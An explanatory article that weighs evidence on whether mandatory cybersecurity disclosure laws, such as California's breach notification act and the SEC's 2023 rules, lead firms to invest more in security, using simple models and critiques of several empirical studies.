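# Does mandatory cybersecurity disclosure make firms invest more in security?

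## What disclosure mandates require and how they could raise security spending

Mandatory cybersecurity disclosure laws require organisations to reveal information about their computer security. Some cover past break-ins, and others cover the precautions a firm takes. Legislators pass these laws so that victims of identity theft can protect their accounts, investors can judge risk, and government agencies can see who is under attack. They also hope that firms will spend more on preventing security failures if they have to disclose them.

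Security investment is the money, staff and effort a firm puts into preventing, detecting and containing intrusions. Firms rarely publish how much they invest, so researchers use proxies, such as the age of a firm's server software or the number of breaches in a state. How closely the proxy reflects spending varies a good deal from study to study.

### Three kinds of duty

A breach notification law requires an organisation to tell people when an outsider has obtained their personal data. The first in the United States was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1386* (2002). It covers anyone who does business in California and holds computerised personal information. The act defines this as a name combined with a Social Security number, a driving licence or state identity card number, or a financial account number with its access code. If an unauthorised person acquires unencrypted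 data of this kind, the business must notify every affected California resident without unreasonable delay, though the police can ask it to wait. If the business would have to contact more than 500,000 people or spend more than $250,000 to notify them, it may instead give notice by email, on its website and through statewide media. Customers injured by a violation can sue for damages.

Under incident reporting rules, firms send the information to a government body, often in confidence, so the public may never hear of the event. The main American example is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022 to give the government a clearer view of attacks on essential services. Operators of critical infrastructure will have to report substantial incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours and ransom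 payments within 24, according to *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (SC Media, 2026). The duty is not yet in force. CISA missed its statutory deadline for the detailed rule, and *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported on November 10, 2026 that the rule was still awaiting White House review.

Practice disclosure requires a firm to describe publicly how it manages security, whether or not anyone has broken in. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies listed on US stock markets, adopted such a requirement in 2023. According to JD Supra's *SEC Adopts New Rule on Cybersecurity*, a new Item 106 of the SEC's disclosure regulation requires companies to describe their risk management, strategy and governance for cybersecurity. Companies include this description in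 their annual report, under Item 1C. Several recent state laws on advanced AI models impose the same kind of duty.

The categories partly overlap. The SEC's 2023 rule also requires listed companies to disclose material incidents under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K. This resembles breach notification because the public learns of a particular event, but the disclosure is meant for investors and is required even if no personal data was stolen.

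None of these duties sets a minimum level of security. A firm with poor defences can comply in full by admitting to a breach, filing a report or describing those defences accurately. Any effect on spending must come from how other people react, or from how managers expect them to react.

### How the US regimes developed

California's governor approved SB 1386 on September 25, 2002, and the act took effect on July 1, 2003. A data breach that happened to occur while the bill was before the legislature helped it pass. Murciano-Goroff (2019), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms’ Investment*, recounts that hackers entered a data centre that held sensitive information about state officials, including legislators, and that the centre's managers took two months to tell the officials. The bill then passed quickly, with no votes against.

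The act's opening findings discuss only identity theft, not security spending. They state that the Los Angeles County Sheriff received 1,932 identity theft cases in 2000, more than double the previous year's number, and that victims must act fast to limit the damage. Murciano-Goroff nevertheless says that legislators also intended to shame firms with weak security, and supporters of later laws made that argument openly. A notification law could therefore achieve its written purpose, by helping people freeze their credit in time, without changing security investment.

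No other state followed California until 2005. Many states passed laws that year and the next, many of them closely copying the California text. South Dakota enacted its law in March 2018, and Alabama became the fiftieth state shortly afterwards, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Alabama Governor Signs Data Breach Notification Law* (2018). The laws differ in some details. Alabama, for instance, requires notice within 45 days, but only if the breach is reasonably likely to cause substantial harm, a condition that California's act lacks. Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, tabulate further differences, including whether firms must notify the state attorney general and whether private individuals can sue over late notification.

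The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1035* (2019), an analysis of a proposed amendment, also describes repeated changes to California's own rules. In 2004 the legislature added a separate duty to maintain "reasonable security procedures and practices", which is a security standard, though a vague one, and not a disclosure rule. A 2011 act made organisations send the attorney general a sample of any notice going to more than 500 residents. A 2016 act narrowed the exemption for encrypted data by requiring notice when the thief also obtained the key. The state amended its notification section again in October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB446* (2025). Because California's requirements differed in 2003, 2005 and 2012, a study that covers those years may attribute to disclosure the effects of the 2004 security duty.

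Securities regulation developed separately. The SEC's *CF Disclosure Guidance* (2011) set out the views of the agency's staff and was expressly not a rule. It acknowledged that no existing requirement mentioned cybersecurity, but explained how general duties to report significant risks could cover it. It added that securities law did not require companies to publish details that would give intruders a "roadmap". Further guidance followed in 2018. *SEC Issues Final Rules on Cybersecurity Risk Management*, a notice from NIRI, the professional association for investor relations, quotes the Commission's later conclusion that under-disclosure persisted despite both documents. The SEC (2023) therefore replaced advice with specific obligations in its final rule.

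### From a breach to a budget

The argument that notification raises security investment depends on a sequence of events, and a failure at any point weakens everything after it.

The firm first has to detect the incident. California's duty begins only "following discovery or notification of the breach". A firm may learn of a break-in from its own staff or from outside. *Public disclosure of data breaches* (Romanosky, Sharp and Acquisti, 2014) describes two retailers that were alerted by outsiders: Neiman Marcus by a payment card processor and Target by law enforcement. It also notes that some firms never find out.

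Next the firm has to disclose. It may hide the breach illegally, although privacy lawyers told Romanosky and colleagues that firms are well aware of the penalties. It may also be legally exempt because the data were encrypted, too few records were involved or harm was unlikely. Firms that did disclose took an average of 40 days to give notice after discovering a breach, with a median of 30, according to state attorney general figures cited by the Assembly committee.

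Someone also has to read the disclosure and be able to act on it. Under the original SB 1386, firms normally notified only the affected customers. A person choosing between two shops had no official list to check until California began publishing notices in 2012. Vaaler and Greenwood describe the ideal as a "market" for data privacy, in which consumers learn which firms protect data well and buy from them. Such a market needs information that people can find and compare.

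The reader must then impose a cost on the firm. Customers can leave or sue, investors can sell their shares, and officials can fine it. The SEC's 2011 guidance lists the usual costs of a breach: repairs, incentives to keep customers, extra protection, lost revenue, litigation and damage to reputation. The total can be large; Romanosky and colleagues report that a 2007 breach cost the retailer TJX more than $250 million. But such totals combine the cost of the breach itself with the cost of other people knowing about it, and a disclosure law can add only to the second.

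Managers also have to foresee that cost before any breach happens and believe it could fall on them. Finally, they have to respond with prevention, such as firewalls, software updates and staff training. Monitoring systems also count under the wider definition of security investment. Crisis lawyers, call centres and public relations do not count, though they also reduce the cost of a disclosed breach.

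The sequence changes with the kind of duty. Where firms must disclose their security practices, they have to do so every year, whether or not they detect an incident, and a manager may prefer to fix a weakness before having to describe it. Under confidential incident reporting, the public doesn't see the report, so only the agency could penalize the firm. SB 1386 exempts encrypted data from its duty to notify, so the law can prompt firms to encrypt even if customers never read the notification letters.

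### A small model of the firm's choice

Economists usually treat security spending as a trade-off between the price of protection and the losses it avoids. The standard starting point is a 2002 paper by Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb. As Romanosky and colleagues summarise it, a firm should spend where the marginal gain is greatest, which is not necessarily on its worst vulnerability, and should spend much less than the loss it expects from a breach.

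A simple version shows what disclosure would have to change. Let *z* be the firm's annual security spending in millions of dollars. With no spending, the chance of a breach in the year is *v*. Spending reduces that chance to *v*/(1 + *az*), where *a* measures how productive the spending is. A breach costs the firm *L*, counting only the losses that the firm itself bears. It chooses *z* to make the following total as small as possible:

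*z* + *vL*/(1 + *az*)

The first term is the security bill and the second is the expected loss. The best choice is the point at which one more dollar of spending saves exactly one dollar of expected loss, which gives

*z* = (√(*avL*) − 1)/*a*

If *v* = 0.4, *a* = 10 and a breach costs the firm $1 million, then *avL* is 4, its square root is 2, and the firm spends $100,000. If disclosure adds $1.25 million in losses from lawsuits and lost customers, *L* rises to $2.25 million, the square root becomes 3, and spending doubles to $200,000.

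| Firm's own loss from a breach | Security spending | Chance of a breach in the year |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 million | $100,000 | 20.0% |
| $1.05 million | about $104,900 | 19.5% |
| $2.25 million | $200,000 | 13.3% |

In the middle row, disclosure raises the firm's loss by only 5%, and spending goes up by about $4,900. Among a thousand such firms, the expected number of breaches would fall from 200 to 195, a change that ordinary year-to-year variation would easily hide. The average firm's incentive can change this little even if a few cases are very expensive and very public. Suppose the firm detects and discloses 40% of its breaches, and one disclosure in ten sets off the full $1.25 million reaction. The expected addition to *L* is then 4% of $1.25 million, or $50,000.

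With these values, a firm that stands to lose less than $250,000 spends nothing on security, because the first dollar of protection saves less than a dollar. Doubling its potential loss from $100,000 to $200,000 therefore doesn't change its spending. The numbers are invented, and real firms have other reasons to buy some security, but the model gives a reason to expect larger responses from firms with more at stake.

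Romanosky and colleagues build a richer model that adds two complications. One is that firms can spend after a breach as well as before it. If $250,000 of customer support and credit monitoring removed $750,000 of the $1.25 million reaction, the firm's loss from a disclosed breach would fall from $2.25 million to $1.75 million, and it would spend about $165,000 on prevention instead of $200,000. Disclosure would still raise security investment, but by less than if the firm could not reduce its losses after a breach.

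The other complication is that helping customers protect themselves can weaken a firm's incentive to invest in security. Romanosky and colleagues assume that the firm pays some fraction of the harm its customers suffer from identity theft, mainly through litigation. Notification can raise that fraction, since a victim who never hears of a breach can hardly trace a fraud back to it. But notification also lets customers close accounts and watch their credit reports, which reduces the harm itself. If notification works very well for customers, there is less harm left for the firm to pay for.

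### Why a duty to disclose can discourage looking

A firm can reduce its expected disclosure costs by having fewer breaches or by discovering fewer of them. The incentive to discover fewer can be strong. In the same example, the firm that spends $100,000 has a 20% chance of a breach each year. Suppose a monitoring system costs $40,000 a year, catches every intrusion, and saves $300,000 per breach through early containment. With no disclosure law, the system's expected annual benefit is 20% of $300,000, or $60,000, so the firm buys it.

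Under a notification law, each breach the firm discovers also triggers the $1.25 million reaction. If the breach would otherwise have stayed hidden, finding it leaves the firm $950,000 worse off, and the monitoring no longer pays. This result depends on how many breaches would come to light anyway, through card processors, the police or the thieves. In this example, the firm would still buy the system only if at least 92% of breaches would surface without it. Lawsuits over slow discovery would lower that threshold.

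Concealing a known breach is illegal, but a notification duty alone does not penalize a firm for failing to look for one. A firm that stops looking also has less reason to prevent breaches, because it will face a public reaction to fewer of them.

### How researchers look for an effect

Comparing firms before and after a law takes effect is not enough to measure the law's effect, because security changes for many other reasons. Murciano-Goroff's data, for example, track the age of the software that runs company websites, on the assumption that firms that install updates promptly take more care over security. In July 2002, two months before California's governor approved SB 1386, news broke of a serious bug in Apache, the most widely used web server program, and firms all over the country updated at once. A researcher who simply compared firms before and after the law could easily have attributed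 those updates to it.

Difference-in-differences addresses this with a comparison group. Suppose, with invented figures, that the average age of server software falls from 20 months to 17 in a state with a new law, and from 22 to 20 in a state without one. The first group improved by three months and the second by two, so the method attributes the extra month to the law. The groups can start at different levels, but they must have been moving in parallel before the law and would have had to continue doing so without it. Researchers cannot observe what would have happened without the law, so they check the trends in earlier years and look for groups that the law should not have affected. Murciano-Goroff uses financial firms as such a group because a federal statute already required them to disclose breaches.

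Staggered adoption extends the idea to many laws. States passed their notification laws in different years between 2003 and 2018, so a state without a law in 2010 can serve as a comparison for one that adopted in 2009, and later become a treated state. Vaaler and Greenwood apply this to 50 states and the District of Columbia from 2005 to 2019, which gives 765 observations, one per state per year. Because the adoption dates vary, a single national event is less likely to explain the result. But their breach records begin in 2005, two years after California's law took effect, so the most influential law has no "before" period and contributes nothing to the estimated effect.

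### The residence problem

Breach notification laws apply to firms according to where their customers live, not where the firms are headquartered. Security Sales & Integration's *New State Privacy Regulation Affects Businesses Nationwide* (2003), a trade press notice from the month California's SB 1386 took effect, warned organisations across the country that the act applied to them if they stored data on Californians. An Ohio retailer that stored data on customers in Los Angeles was therefore covered from the first day, but a study that sorts firms by headquarters would place it in the untreated group.

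Comparing firms across states usually makes a law look weaker than it is, because national firms based elsewhere also respond to it. If the law led Californian firms to update their software a month sooner, and national firms based elsewhere to update theirs 0.6 of a month sooner, the comparison would show an effect of only 0.4 of a month. The problem grows as more states adopt laws. A national chain that already complied with forty state laws had little reason to change anything when Alabama passed the fiftieth, so a study of late adoptions mostly measures the effect of one more law rather than the effect of requiring notification at all.

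Murciano-Goroff therefore studies businesses with local customers, such as restaurants, grocers, florists and nursing facilities, and leaves out firms in Oregon, Nevada and Arizona, which border California. A florist in Georgia probably holds no data on Californians, so it makes a fair comparison for a florist in San Diego. But local businesses don't hold the largest stores of personal data, and their response may be a poor guide to how a national retailer or a credit bureau behaves.

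### The visibility problem

Studies that count breaches face a different problem because the laws help produce the data. Notification leads to letters, news reports and, in some states, entries in a public register about breaches that might otherwise have been known only to the firm and the thief. Vaaler and Greenwood rely on the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a non-profit that compiles breaches from government agencies and the media, and they find that 14 states began publishing breach information between 2005 and 2019.

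Suppose a state has 100 breaches a year and outsiders learn of 20. After a new disclosure law, firms invest more in security and breaches fall to 80, but outsiders now learn of half of them. Recorded breaches double to 40 even though actual breaches have fallen by a fifth. A researcher who relied on the records alone would conclude that the law had increased breaches.

Vaaler and Greenwood adjust for each year's national trend, which removes general growth in reporting but not a jump in one state when its own law takes effect. They therefore also look separately at healthcare breaches, which reach the database largely through a federal department, and at breaches that did not come from state attorneys general. They use separate federal data on identity theft as another check. They argue that better reporting is unlikely to have exactly cancelled out a real decline, especially where a state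 passed its law and began publishing notices in different years (nine years apart in California). This is a reasonable defence against the register effect, but it does not address the letters and press coverage that begin with the law itself.

Murciano-Goroff's measure avoids the problem. Both before and after the law, the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of web pages, recorded which server software a company's site was running, whether or not anyone had broken into it. But the measure covers only web servers, and a firm can keep its web server current while neglecting the systems behind it.

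## The view that disclosure mandates raise security investment

Supporters of disclosure mandates argue that firms invest more in security when they know that a security failure will become public. In the United States, *Who's afraid of the SEC*, a brief from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, takes this position but concedes that researchers still disagree about how strong the effect is. In Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius, Asghari and colleagues (2023), in *The GDPR's Rules on Data Breaches*, make a similar argument about the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires organisations to report most breaches to a data protection authority and to warn the people affected if the risk to them is high. They expect fear of fines and bad publicity to push organisations to improve their security.

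European experience can't show whether disclosure mandates alone raise security investment, because the GDPR also requires "appropriate" security and allows heavy fines. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues accept that the effect of notification would be hard to separate from that of the GDPR's other requirements. California's 2002 act set no security standard, so the effect of disclosure is easier to isolate there. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) repeats Telang's classification of such laws as ex-post regulation, which imposes consequences on a firm after a breach and does not prescribe precautions beforehand.

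### Server software as a record of effort

Murciano-Goroff took the closest look at what firms did, using web server records. He began with 271,579 American firms that had a website and at least 50 employees, and found records for 213,810 of them in the Internet Archive. When a browser requests a page, the server's response usually includes the name and version of its software. He took one such response per firm per month from 2000 to 2018, looked up when each version was released, and calculated its age in months. A version released in January is five months old in June and, if the firm doesn't update it, six months old in July.

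Updates are free to download, but staff may have to take the site offline, test the new version and rewrite any pages that no longer work. Software age therefore reflects a kind of security effort that rarely appears in company accounts. The measure works best for Apache, which did not update itself at the time. Administrators usually heard of new versions through an email list, so a recent version was a fair sign that someone had decided to install it. Murciano-Goroff contrasts updating with encryption, which limits the harm from a breach without preventing it and which hospitals in states with notification laws adopted more often.

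To test California's law, he kept only firms in local trades. This left 14,259 Apache users whose version was visible, or 15,087 including those that hid it. Californian firms already ran newer software before the law (17.8 months old on average in July 2002, against 19.2 elsewhere). His difference-in-differences regression keeps this earlier gap out of the estimated effect.

About a tenth of the replies named the software but not the version, so he estimated the effect under different assumptions about which version those firms were running.

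| Firms and assumption | Change in software age after the law | Average age | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache, visible versions only | 0.330 months newer | 19.42 months | 1.7% |
| Apache, hidden versions assumed to be the newest | 0.485 months newer | 17.75 months | 2.7% |
| Apache, hidden versions assumed to be average | 0.363 months newer | 19.42 months | 1.9% |
| Microsoft | 0.111 months newer (not significant) | 45.41 months | 0.2% |

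The firms that hid their software versions had generally used newer software before they began hiding them. That gives some support to the 2.7% figure, though the range is narrow in any case.

The average fall of 0.33 months, or about ten days, does not show how the change was spread across firms. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues describe it as firms updating one to four weeks earlier, but the average would have fallen by the same amount if one Californian firm in 50 had moved to a version 16.5 months newer and the other 49 had changed nothing. The law may have led many firms to update slightly sooner, or a few to make a long-overdue upgrade.

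The Microsoft result is harder to interpret because replies from Microsoft servers give only the major version. Between major releases, a firm that installed every security patch would look the same as one that installed none. Microsoft had also begun to automate its updates in 2001. The lack of a significant effect is therefore weak evidence that the law didn't work, but it means the positive finding comes from only about half of the local firms whose software Murciano-Goroff could identify.

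### A single treated state

The main statistical weakness is that California was the only state with a law. Firms in one state share influences unrelated to disclosure, such as a popular local hosting company. If one of these led Californian firms to update in 2003, the updates would look like an effect of the law. A researcher can allow for such local shifts when many states adopt a law, by seeing how much their results differ, but not when only one does. The usual correction, which groups firms by state, then gives a margin of error that is too small, because the regression fits California's average change exactly, leaving none of it unexplained.

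Murciano-Goroff reports a standard error of 0.128 months for the main estimate. Taken at face value, that puts the effect 2.6 standard errors from zero, past the usual threshold for statistical significance of about two. But he also reports a standard error of 0.003 months, or about two hours, for the difference between large and small firms. Monthly snapshots of company websites cannot measure anything that precisely, which suggests that his other standard errors are too small as well.

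An appendix to the paper compares California with a synthetic control, a weighted blend of other states chosen to resemble California before the law. Over the 17 months after the law, Californian software was on average 0.25 months newer than the blend, which is close to the main estimate but not statistically distinguishable from zero. The monthly differences ranged from 1.2 months newer to 1.4 months older, and Californian software was older in five of the 17 months. The comparison therefore supports the direction of the main result but not its apparent precision.

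The period before the law is also short. Murciano-Goroff says he confines the analysis to the months after July 2002 because of the Apache bug that month. That leaves about two months of data before the governor signed the act in September 2002, or a year before it took effect in July 2003. Murciano-Goroff's chart does show Californian and other firms moving together before the bug as well, which is somewhat reassuring.

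California's separate duty to maintain reasonable security is a smaller concern. Krasnow and Perkins (2007), in *Information Security Breaches*, say it took effect on January 1, 2005, so it could have affected only the end of his sample. The synthetic control estimates, which stop before that date, are much the same.

### Large firms and a doubtful minus sign

Murciano-Goroff also reports that the effect was strongest in larger firms. This would matter a good deal for the view, because if exposure drives firms, those with more to lose should respond more. According to his table, the law made software 0.485 months newer in Californian firms with 250 employees or fewer, and a further 1.041 months newer in larger ones. The total effect in larger firms would then be 1.526 months, or 7.9%.

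These figures do not fit the main result. If small firms gained 0.485 months and large firms gained 1.526, the average for all firms must lie between the two, but it is 0.330. Reversing the sign of the difference between large and small firms makes the figures consistent. Small firms then gained 0.485 months and large firms fell behind by 0.556, which gives an average of 0.330 if large firms make up about 15% of the Californian group. The same reversal works under both assumptions about hidden versions, and the implied share of large firms is about 15% each time.

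A minus sign was most likely misprinted. If so, large firms in California ended up with older software than they would otherwise have had, and the paper's claim that firms with more at stake responded more strongly loses most of its support. The remaining support comes from a comparison between busy and quiet websites, where the printed numbers are consistent. Busy sites gained an extra 0.067 months, or about two days, in the main version.

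### From newer software to fewer break-ins

Murciano-Goroff studied whether software age matters for security, using data on 172,613 Apache websites between 2005 and 2018. Of these, 423 belonged to firms that the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse listed as hacked. He estimated how the odds of a hack in a given year varied with software age, controlling for year, industry, number of employees and traffic. The coefficient on age is 0.17, which he interprets to mean that software one month older raises the odds of a hack by 18.53%.

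That interpretation is wrong, because the regression uses the natural logarithm of age. A one-unit rise in the logarithm means that age has multiplied by about 2.72, for example from 10 months to 27. The 18.53% belongs to that jump, not to a single month. The correct relation is

odds after ÷ odds before = (age after ÷ age before)^0.17

Doubling the age of a server's software raises the odds by 12.5%, but one extra month at the average age of 19.4 months raises them by less than 1%.

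Murciano-Goroff does not combine this with his estimate of the law's effect, but doing so implies that the odds of a hack fall by about 0.3%. Software that is 1.7% newer has 0.983 times its former age. The logarithm of 0.983 is about −0.017, and multiplying that by 0.17 gives −0.003. Under the most favourable assumption about hidden versions, the odds fall by 0.5%. The mistaken reading would have given a fall of 5.5%.

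In his data, about four in 10,000 firms suffer a recorded hack each year. Reducing that rate by 0.3% would prevent one recorded hack among 10,000 firms in roughly 85 years.

This estimate may understate what the law achieved. A firm that began updating its web server may also have patched its databases and trained its staff, so the age of its server software would reflect only part of its effort. Or administrators may have updated only the web server. The estimate is also uncertain, with a 95% range from almost zero to double its value, and Murciano-Goroff warns that it describes an association, not a cause. The California result is best taken as modest evidence that some managers took some action on security, but not as evidence of a large effort.

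### Shareholders and lenders

Financial data provide broader but less direct evidence than the web records. Ashraf and Sunder (2023), in *Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?*, studied the staggered passage of the state laws and found that firms' cost of equity fell afterwards. The cost of equity is the yearly return that shareholders require for holding a company's shares, and it falls when they think the company has become less risky. Share prices also rose more than expected on key dates in the passage of the laws. Ashraf and Sunder argue that the laws led managers to take real action against cyber risk, and that shareholders benefited.

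Their best support for this is that the cost of equity fell less for firms that had already acted on cyber risk before the laws. If the laws worked by making managers act, the effect should be smaller at those firms, because they had less left to do.

Shareholders may, however, have demanded a lower return simply because they now expected to hear about breaches. Song (2026), in *The Effect of Data Breach Disclosure Laws on Analysts' Forecasts*, found that stock analysts' earnings forecasts became more accurate and differed less from one another after the laws. This is consistent with outsiders knowing more, though Song notes that greater safety could also produce that result. Firms that had acted early on cyber risk may also have been more open about it, so even the comparison between firms doesn't fully separate the explanations.

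Ashraf and Sunder also found that, after the laws, firms were more likely to increase their cybersecurity investment and to have a cybersecurity officer. Other researchers who studied the same laws found more firms appointing technology executives and fixing weak IT controls. Ashraf and Sunder's finding on investment is the most direct support for the view, but it concerns how many firms raised their investment, and the paper's abstract doesn't give the size of the increases.

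A further difficulty is that Ashraf and Sunder relied entirely on public sources. *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Investments and the Cost of Capital* notes that firms generally keep their security investments private. That study used letters in which the SEC questioned companies about their filings, and found that firms that disclosed such investments could then raise money more cheaply. A firm might therefore appear to increase its security budget, and lower its cost of equity, just by announcing spending it had been doing all along. An officer's appointment is harder to fake, although a company can give an existing manager a new title.

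Lenders reacted in the opposite way to shareholders. Firms in states with notification laws paid on average 0.39 percentage points more on their loans, according to the University of Texas at Arlington's *Study* (2025), which reports research by the accounting professor Chandrani Chatterjee and others. The University of Western Australia's *Data breach laws drive up private debt costs* (2024) explains that lenders were allowing for the future costs of disclosed breaches, such as litigation. If firms had become much safer, lenders might have charged less. But both findings could be correct, because lenders earn only their interest however well a firm does, and so have more reason than shareholders to focus on bad outcomes.

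The loan result counts somewhat against the claim that firms became safer, but it supports the claim that they had a reason to try. A firm with $50 million in loans would pay about $195,000 more a year, whether or not it ever had a breach, detected one, or faced a public reaction. But this encourages security investment only if lenders charge better-protected firms less. The University of Western Australia suggests that "being cyber smart can help".

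### Patents as a trace of security work

In *Data Innovation Complementarity and Firm Growth*, Fedyk, Gomes and colleagues (2024) looked for evidence of investment in firms' patent records. They identified inventors with at least a tenth of their patents in data security, then measured how often those inventors also worked on a firm's other patents. Two to five years after the notification laws, citation-weighted patent counts had risen by about 20 at firms in the top quarter on this measure, more than the whole sample's average count of 17. At the remaining firms, the counts fell by one or two.

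Most of this increase concerns innovation in general. The evidence on security is that the same firms cited data-security patents, including their own, more often. Fedyk and colleagues think the laws prompted security research, which the same engineers then used in other products. They cite the precedent of Amazon, which based its one-click ordering on its technology for transmitting financial information securely.

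Patents are a poor guide to ordinary security spending. More than half of the yearly firm records in the sample show no patents, and a company that hires three analysts to watch its network will not patent anything as a result. The decline in patents among the less inventive firms is equally hard to interpret. In the study's theoretical model, these firms buy security products from the more inventive ones, so their spending could rise while their patents fall. Song also cites work by Liu and Ni in which firms patented less after the laws and adjusted their operations to improve short-term earnings. The patent evidence suggests that a minority of technically strong firms did more security research, but it does not show what the other firms did.

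### What security officers reported

None of these records shows why a firm acted. In 2007 researchers at the Samuelson Law, Technology & Public Policy Clinic at the University of California, Berkeley, interviewed seven information security officers at length about what drove security investment in their organisations. The officers worked in various industries, and the researchers also reviewed the existing literature, according to *CSO Perspective on Security Breach Notification Laws* (2007), a notice from TRUST, a research centre that helped to fund the study.

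Schneier (2007), in *Security-Breach Notification Laws*, quotes the study's main conclusion that "the simple fact of having to publicly notify" led organisations to adopt stronger standards, regardless of the risk of identity theft or how little attention consumers paid to the letters. Officers reported that the duty had given them the authority to introduce new access controls, auditing and encryption. Departments that had worked apart had to cooperate to monitor who was using personal data.

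The officers also learned from other firms' breaches. Some summarised news reports of a breach elsewhere and sent them to staff with the lessons learned. In some organisations a report prompted the reaction "that could have been us", and staff then fixed similar weaknesses in their own systems. Disclosure can therefore raise security at firms other than the one that bears the embarrassment, an effect that the simple model of a firm weighing its own losses leaves out. A comparison between states would tend to miss this effect, because a security officer in Texas can read about a Californian breach as easily as one in Los Angeles can.

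Seven interviews can show that such things happen and how, but not how common they are. Even if two thirds of all security officers held some opinion, seven chosen at random would all share it about 6% of the time, and officers willing to give a long interview about security law are not a random sample. They also have an interest in the answer, because a law that frightens the board makes them more important. The study's published summary contains no budget figures, so the "stronger standards" might have cost a great deal or very little.

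Interviews of this kind work best alongside statistics. Burstein, Mulligan and Thaw argued for this in *Chief Security Officer Study Summary*, which proposed 10 to 15 interviews with security chiefs at large American companies. They wrote that existing models of security decisions generally left out how a legal duty connects with other forces inside an organisation, and that interviews could help researchers interpret quantitative data. The Berkeley officers' accounts help interpret Murciano-Goroff's result by making it more believable that a notification law could lead someone to update a server, but they do not change the size of the measured effect.

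### Why managers might respond to a small penalty

The view depends on managers responding to the penalty they expect, even if the actual penalty is small. In the simple model of the firm's choice, where disclosure adds an average of $50,000 to a $1 million loss, a manager who knows the true figure spends only about $4,900 more on security, while one who expects disclosure to add $500,000 spends about $45,000 more. Famous and expensive cases could keep such estimates high, and the officers who circulated news of other firms' breaches were in effect keeping them high.

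A breach can also be expensive when the public reaction is mild. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues doubt that many people change supplier after a breach. They discuss research by Liang and Telang on the retailer Home Depot, which exposed the bank card details of about 54 million customers in 2014. Most of those customers stayed, even where a competing store was close by, but the steps Home Depot took to keep them cost $300 million. Managers who watched that episode could reasonably have concluded that a disclosed breach is expensive even if few customers leave.

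Firms can respond to the prospect of exposure in ways other than investing in security. *Data Breach Disclosure Laws and Corporate Tax Planning Activities* finds that firms increased their tax planning after the state laws, and interprets this as an effort to save cash for future cyber threats. In *Data Breach Disclosure Laws and Social Responsibility Initiatives*, Song starts from the idea that good works help insure a firm's reputation, and reports that firms increased such activity after the laws. Both findings partly support the view, because they suggest that managers took the prospect of exposure seriously before a breach occurred. However, they show managers preparing to absorb a breach rather than to prevent one.

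If managers invest more in security because they overestimate the harm of disclosing a breach, the effect may fade as they see other firms disclose breaches and carry on. Murciano-Goroff's test of California's law ends in 2005 and the Berkeley interviews date from 2007, when breach notices were much less familiar to managers than they are now.

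## The view that disclosure alone changes little

Other researchers doubt that exposure costs firms enough to make them spend more on security. On this view, a disclosure law gives firms little reason to invest if customers keep buying and investors keep their shares after a breach becomes public. Hydari, Liang and Telang argue in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* that such laws rely on lost revenue, more than lawsuits, to penalize firms. They expect little improvement in security if firms don't lose revenue.

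A manager who spends little on these grounds may be weighing the cost of security against the likely loss. Smith, in *Data breaches harm companies, but not in the way you might think*, quotes Jason Spaltro, a security executive at Sony: "I will not invest $10 million to avoid a possible $1 million loss." He is right in the simple model of the firm's choice, provided the possible loss is $1 million. Much of the evidence for this view therefore concerns how much firms lose once the public knows about a breach.

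### Home Depot's customers

Home Depot, the largest American home improvement chain, apparently did not know about its 2014 breach until September, when the journalist Brian Krebs revealed that criminals had been copying card details from its tills. Hydari and colleagues obtained records of debit card purchases that one large bank processed at 302 Home Depot stores in five states. The records cover the 20 weeks from June 30 to November 16, and the disclosure came in the tenth week.

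The breach hit the whole chain, so Hydari and colleagues had no unaffected stores to use as a comparison. Instead, they compared 188 stores that had a branch of Lowe's, the main competitor, within three miles with 114 that did not. Angry customers with a Lowe's nearby could easily switch, while most others would stay. If customers punished Home Depot for the breach, sales should have fallen further at the stores near a Lowe's.

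The difference-in-differences estimate was almost exactly zero. It stayed close to zero when the researchers changed the three-mile limit to anything from one mile to six, and they found no significant fall in any quarter of the stores when they ranked them by earlier sales. The standard errors they report imply these 95% confidence intervals:

| Measure | Estimated change at stores near a Lowe's | 95% interval |
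|---|---|---|
| Sales, all 302 stores | 0% | −16% to +19% |
| Customer visits, all 302 stores | +1% | −5% to +7% |
| Sales, quarter of stores with the most precise estimate | −9% | −25% to +11% |
| Sales, quarter of stores with the least precise estimate | 0% | −36% to +57% |

The sales data rule out a loss of more than about 16%, which is a weak result for a business with thin margins. The visits data are more useful because they rule out a fall of more than about 5%. The subsamples rule out very little.

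A loss too small for this study to detect could still matter to the company. Home Depot's stores took in about $80 billion that year. If stores near a Lowe's made 62% of those sales, the same as their share of the sample, a 4% drop in their sales over the 11 weeks after the disclosure would have cost the chain about $420 million in revenue, though much less in profit.

The comparison also cannot detect a loss common to both groups. If every store lost 5% of its sales because customers put off a new kitchen or went to a local hardware shop instead, the difference between the groups would still be zero. The study shows that customers did not switch to Lowe's in large numbers, but its conclusion about total revenue goes further than this evidence supports.

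Hydari and colleagues plausibly suggest that customers stayed because shoppers who hear of a breach learn little about the chance of another at the same shop. Federal law also makes a card issuer prove that a disputed credit card charge was authorised, so cardholders have less to fear from fraud. Customers may therefore forgive card theft from a retailer most easily of all breaches, and a single retailer is a narrow basis for judging fifty state laws.

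### How long customers stay away

Studies that follow individual customers do find a reaction. Janakiraman, Lim and Rishika (2018) compared a single retailer's customers whose data had leaked with those whose data had not, and found that the first group cut its spending significantly. This design doesn't depend on having a competitor nearby, so it can detect losses that the Home Depot comparison would miss. But the effect faded, and some customers only moved to one of the retailer's other sales channels that the breach had not affected.

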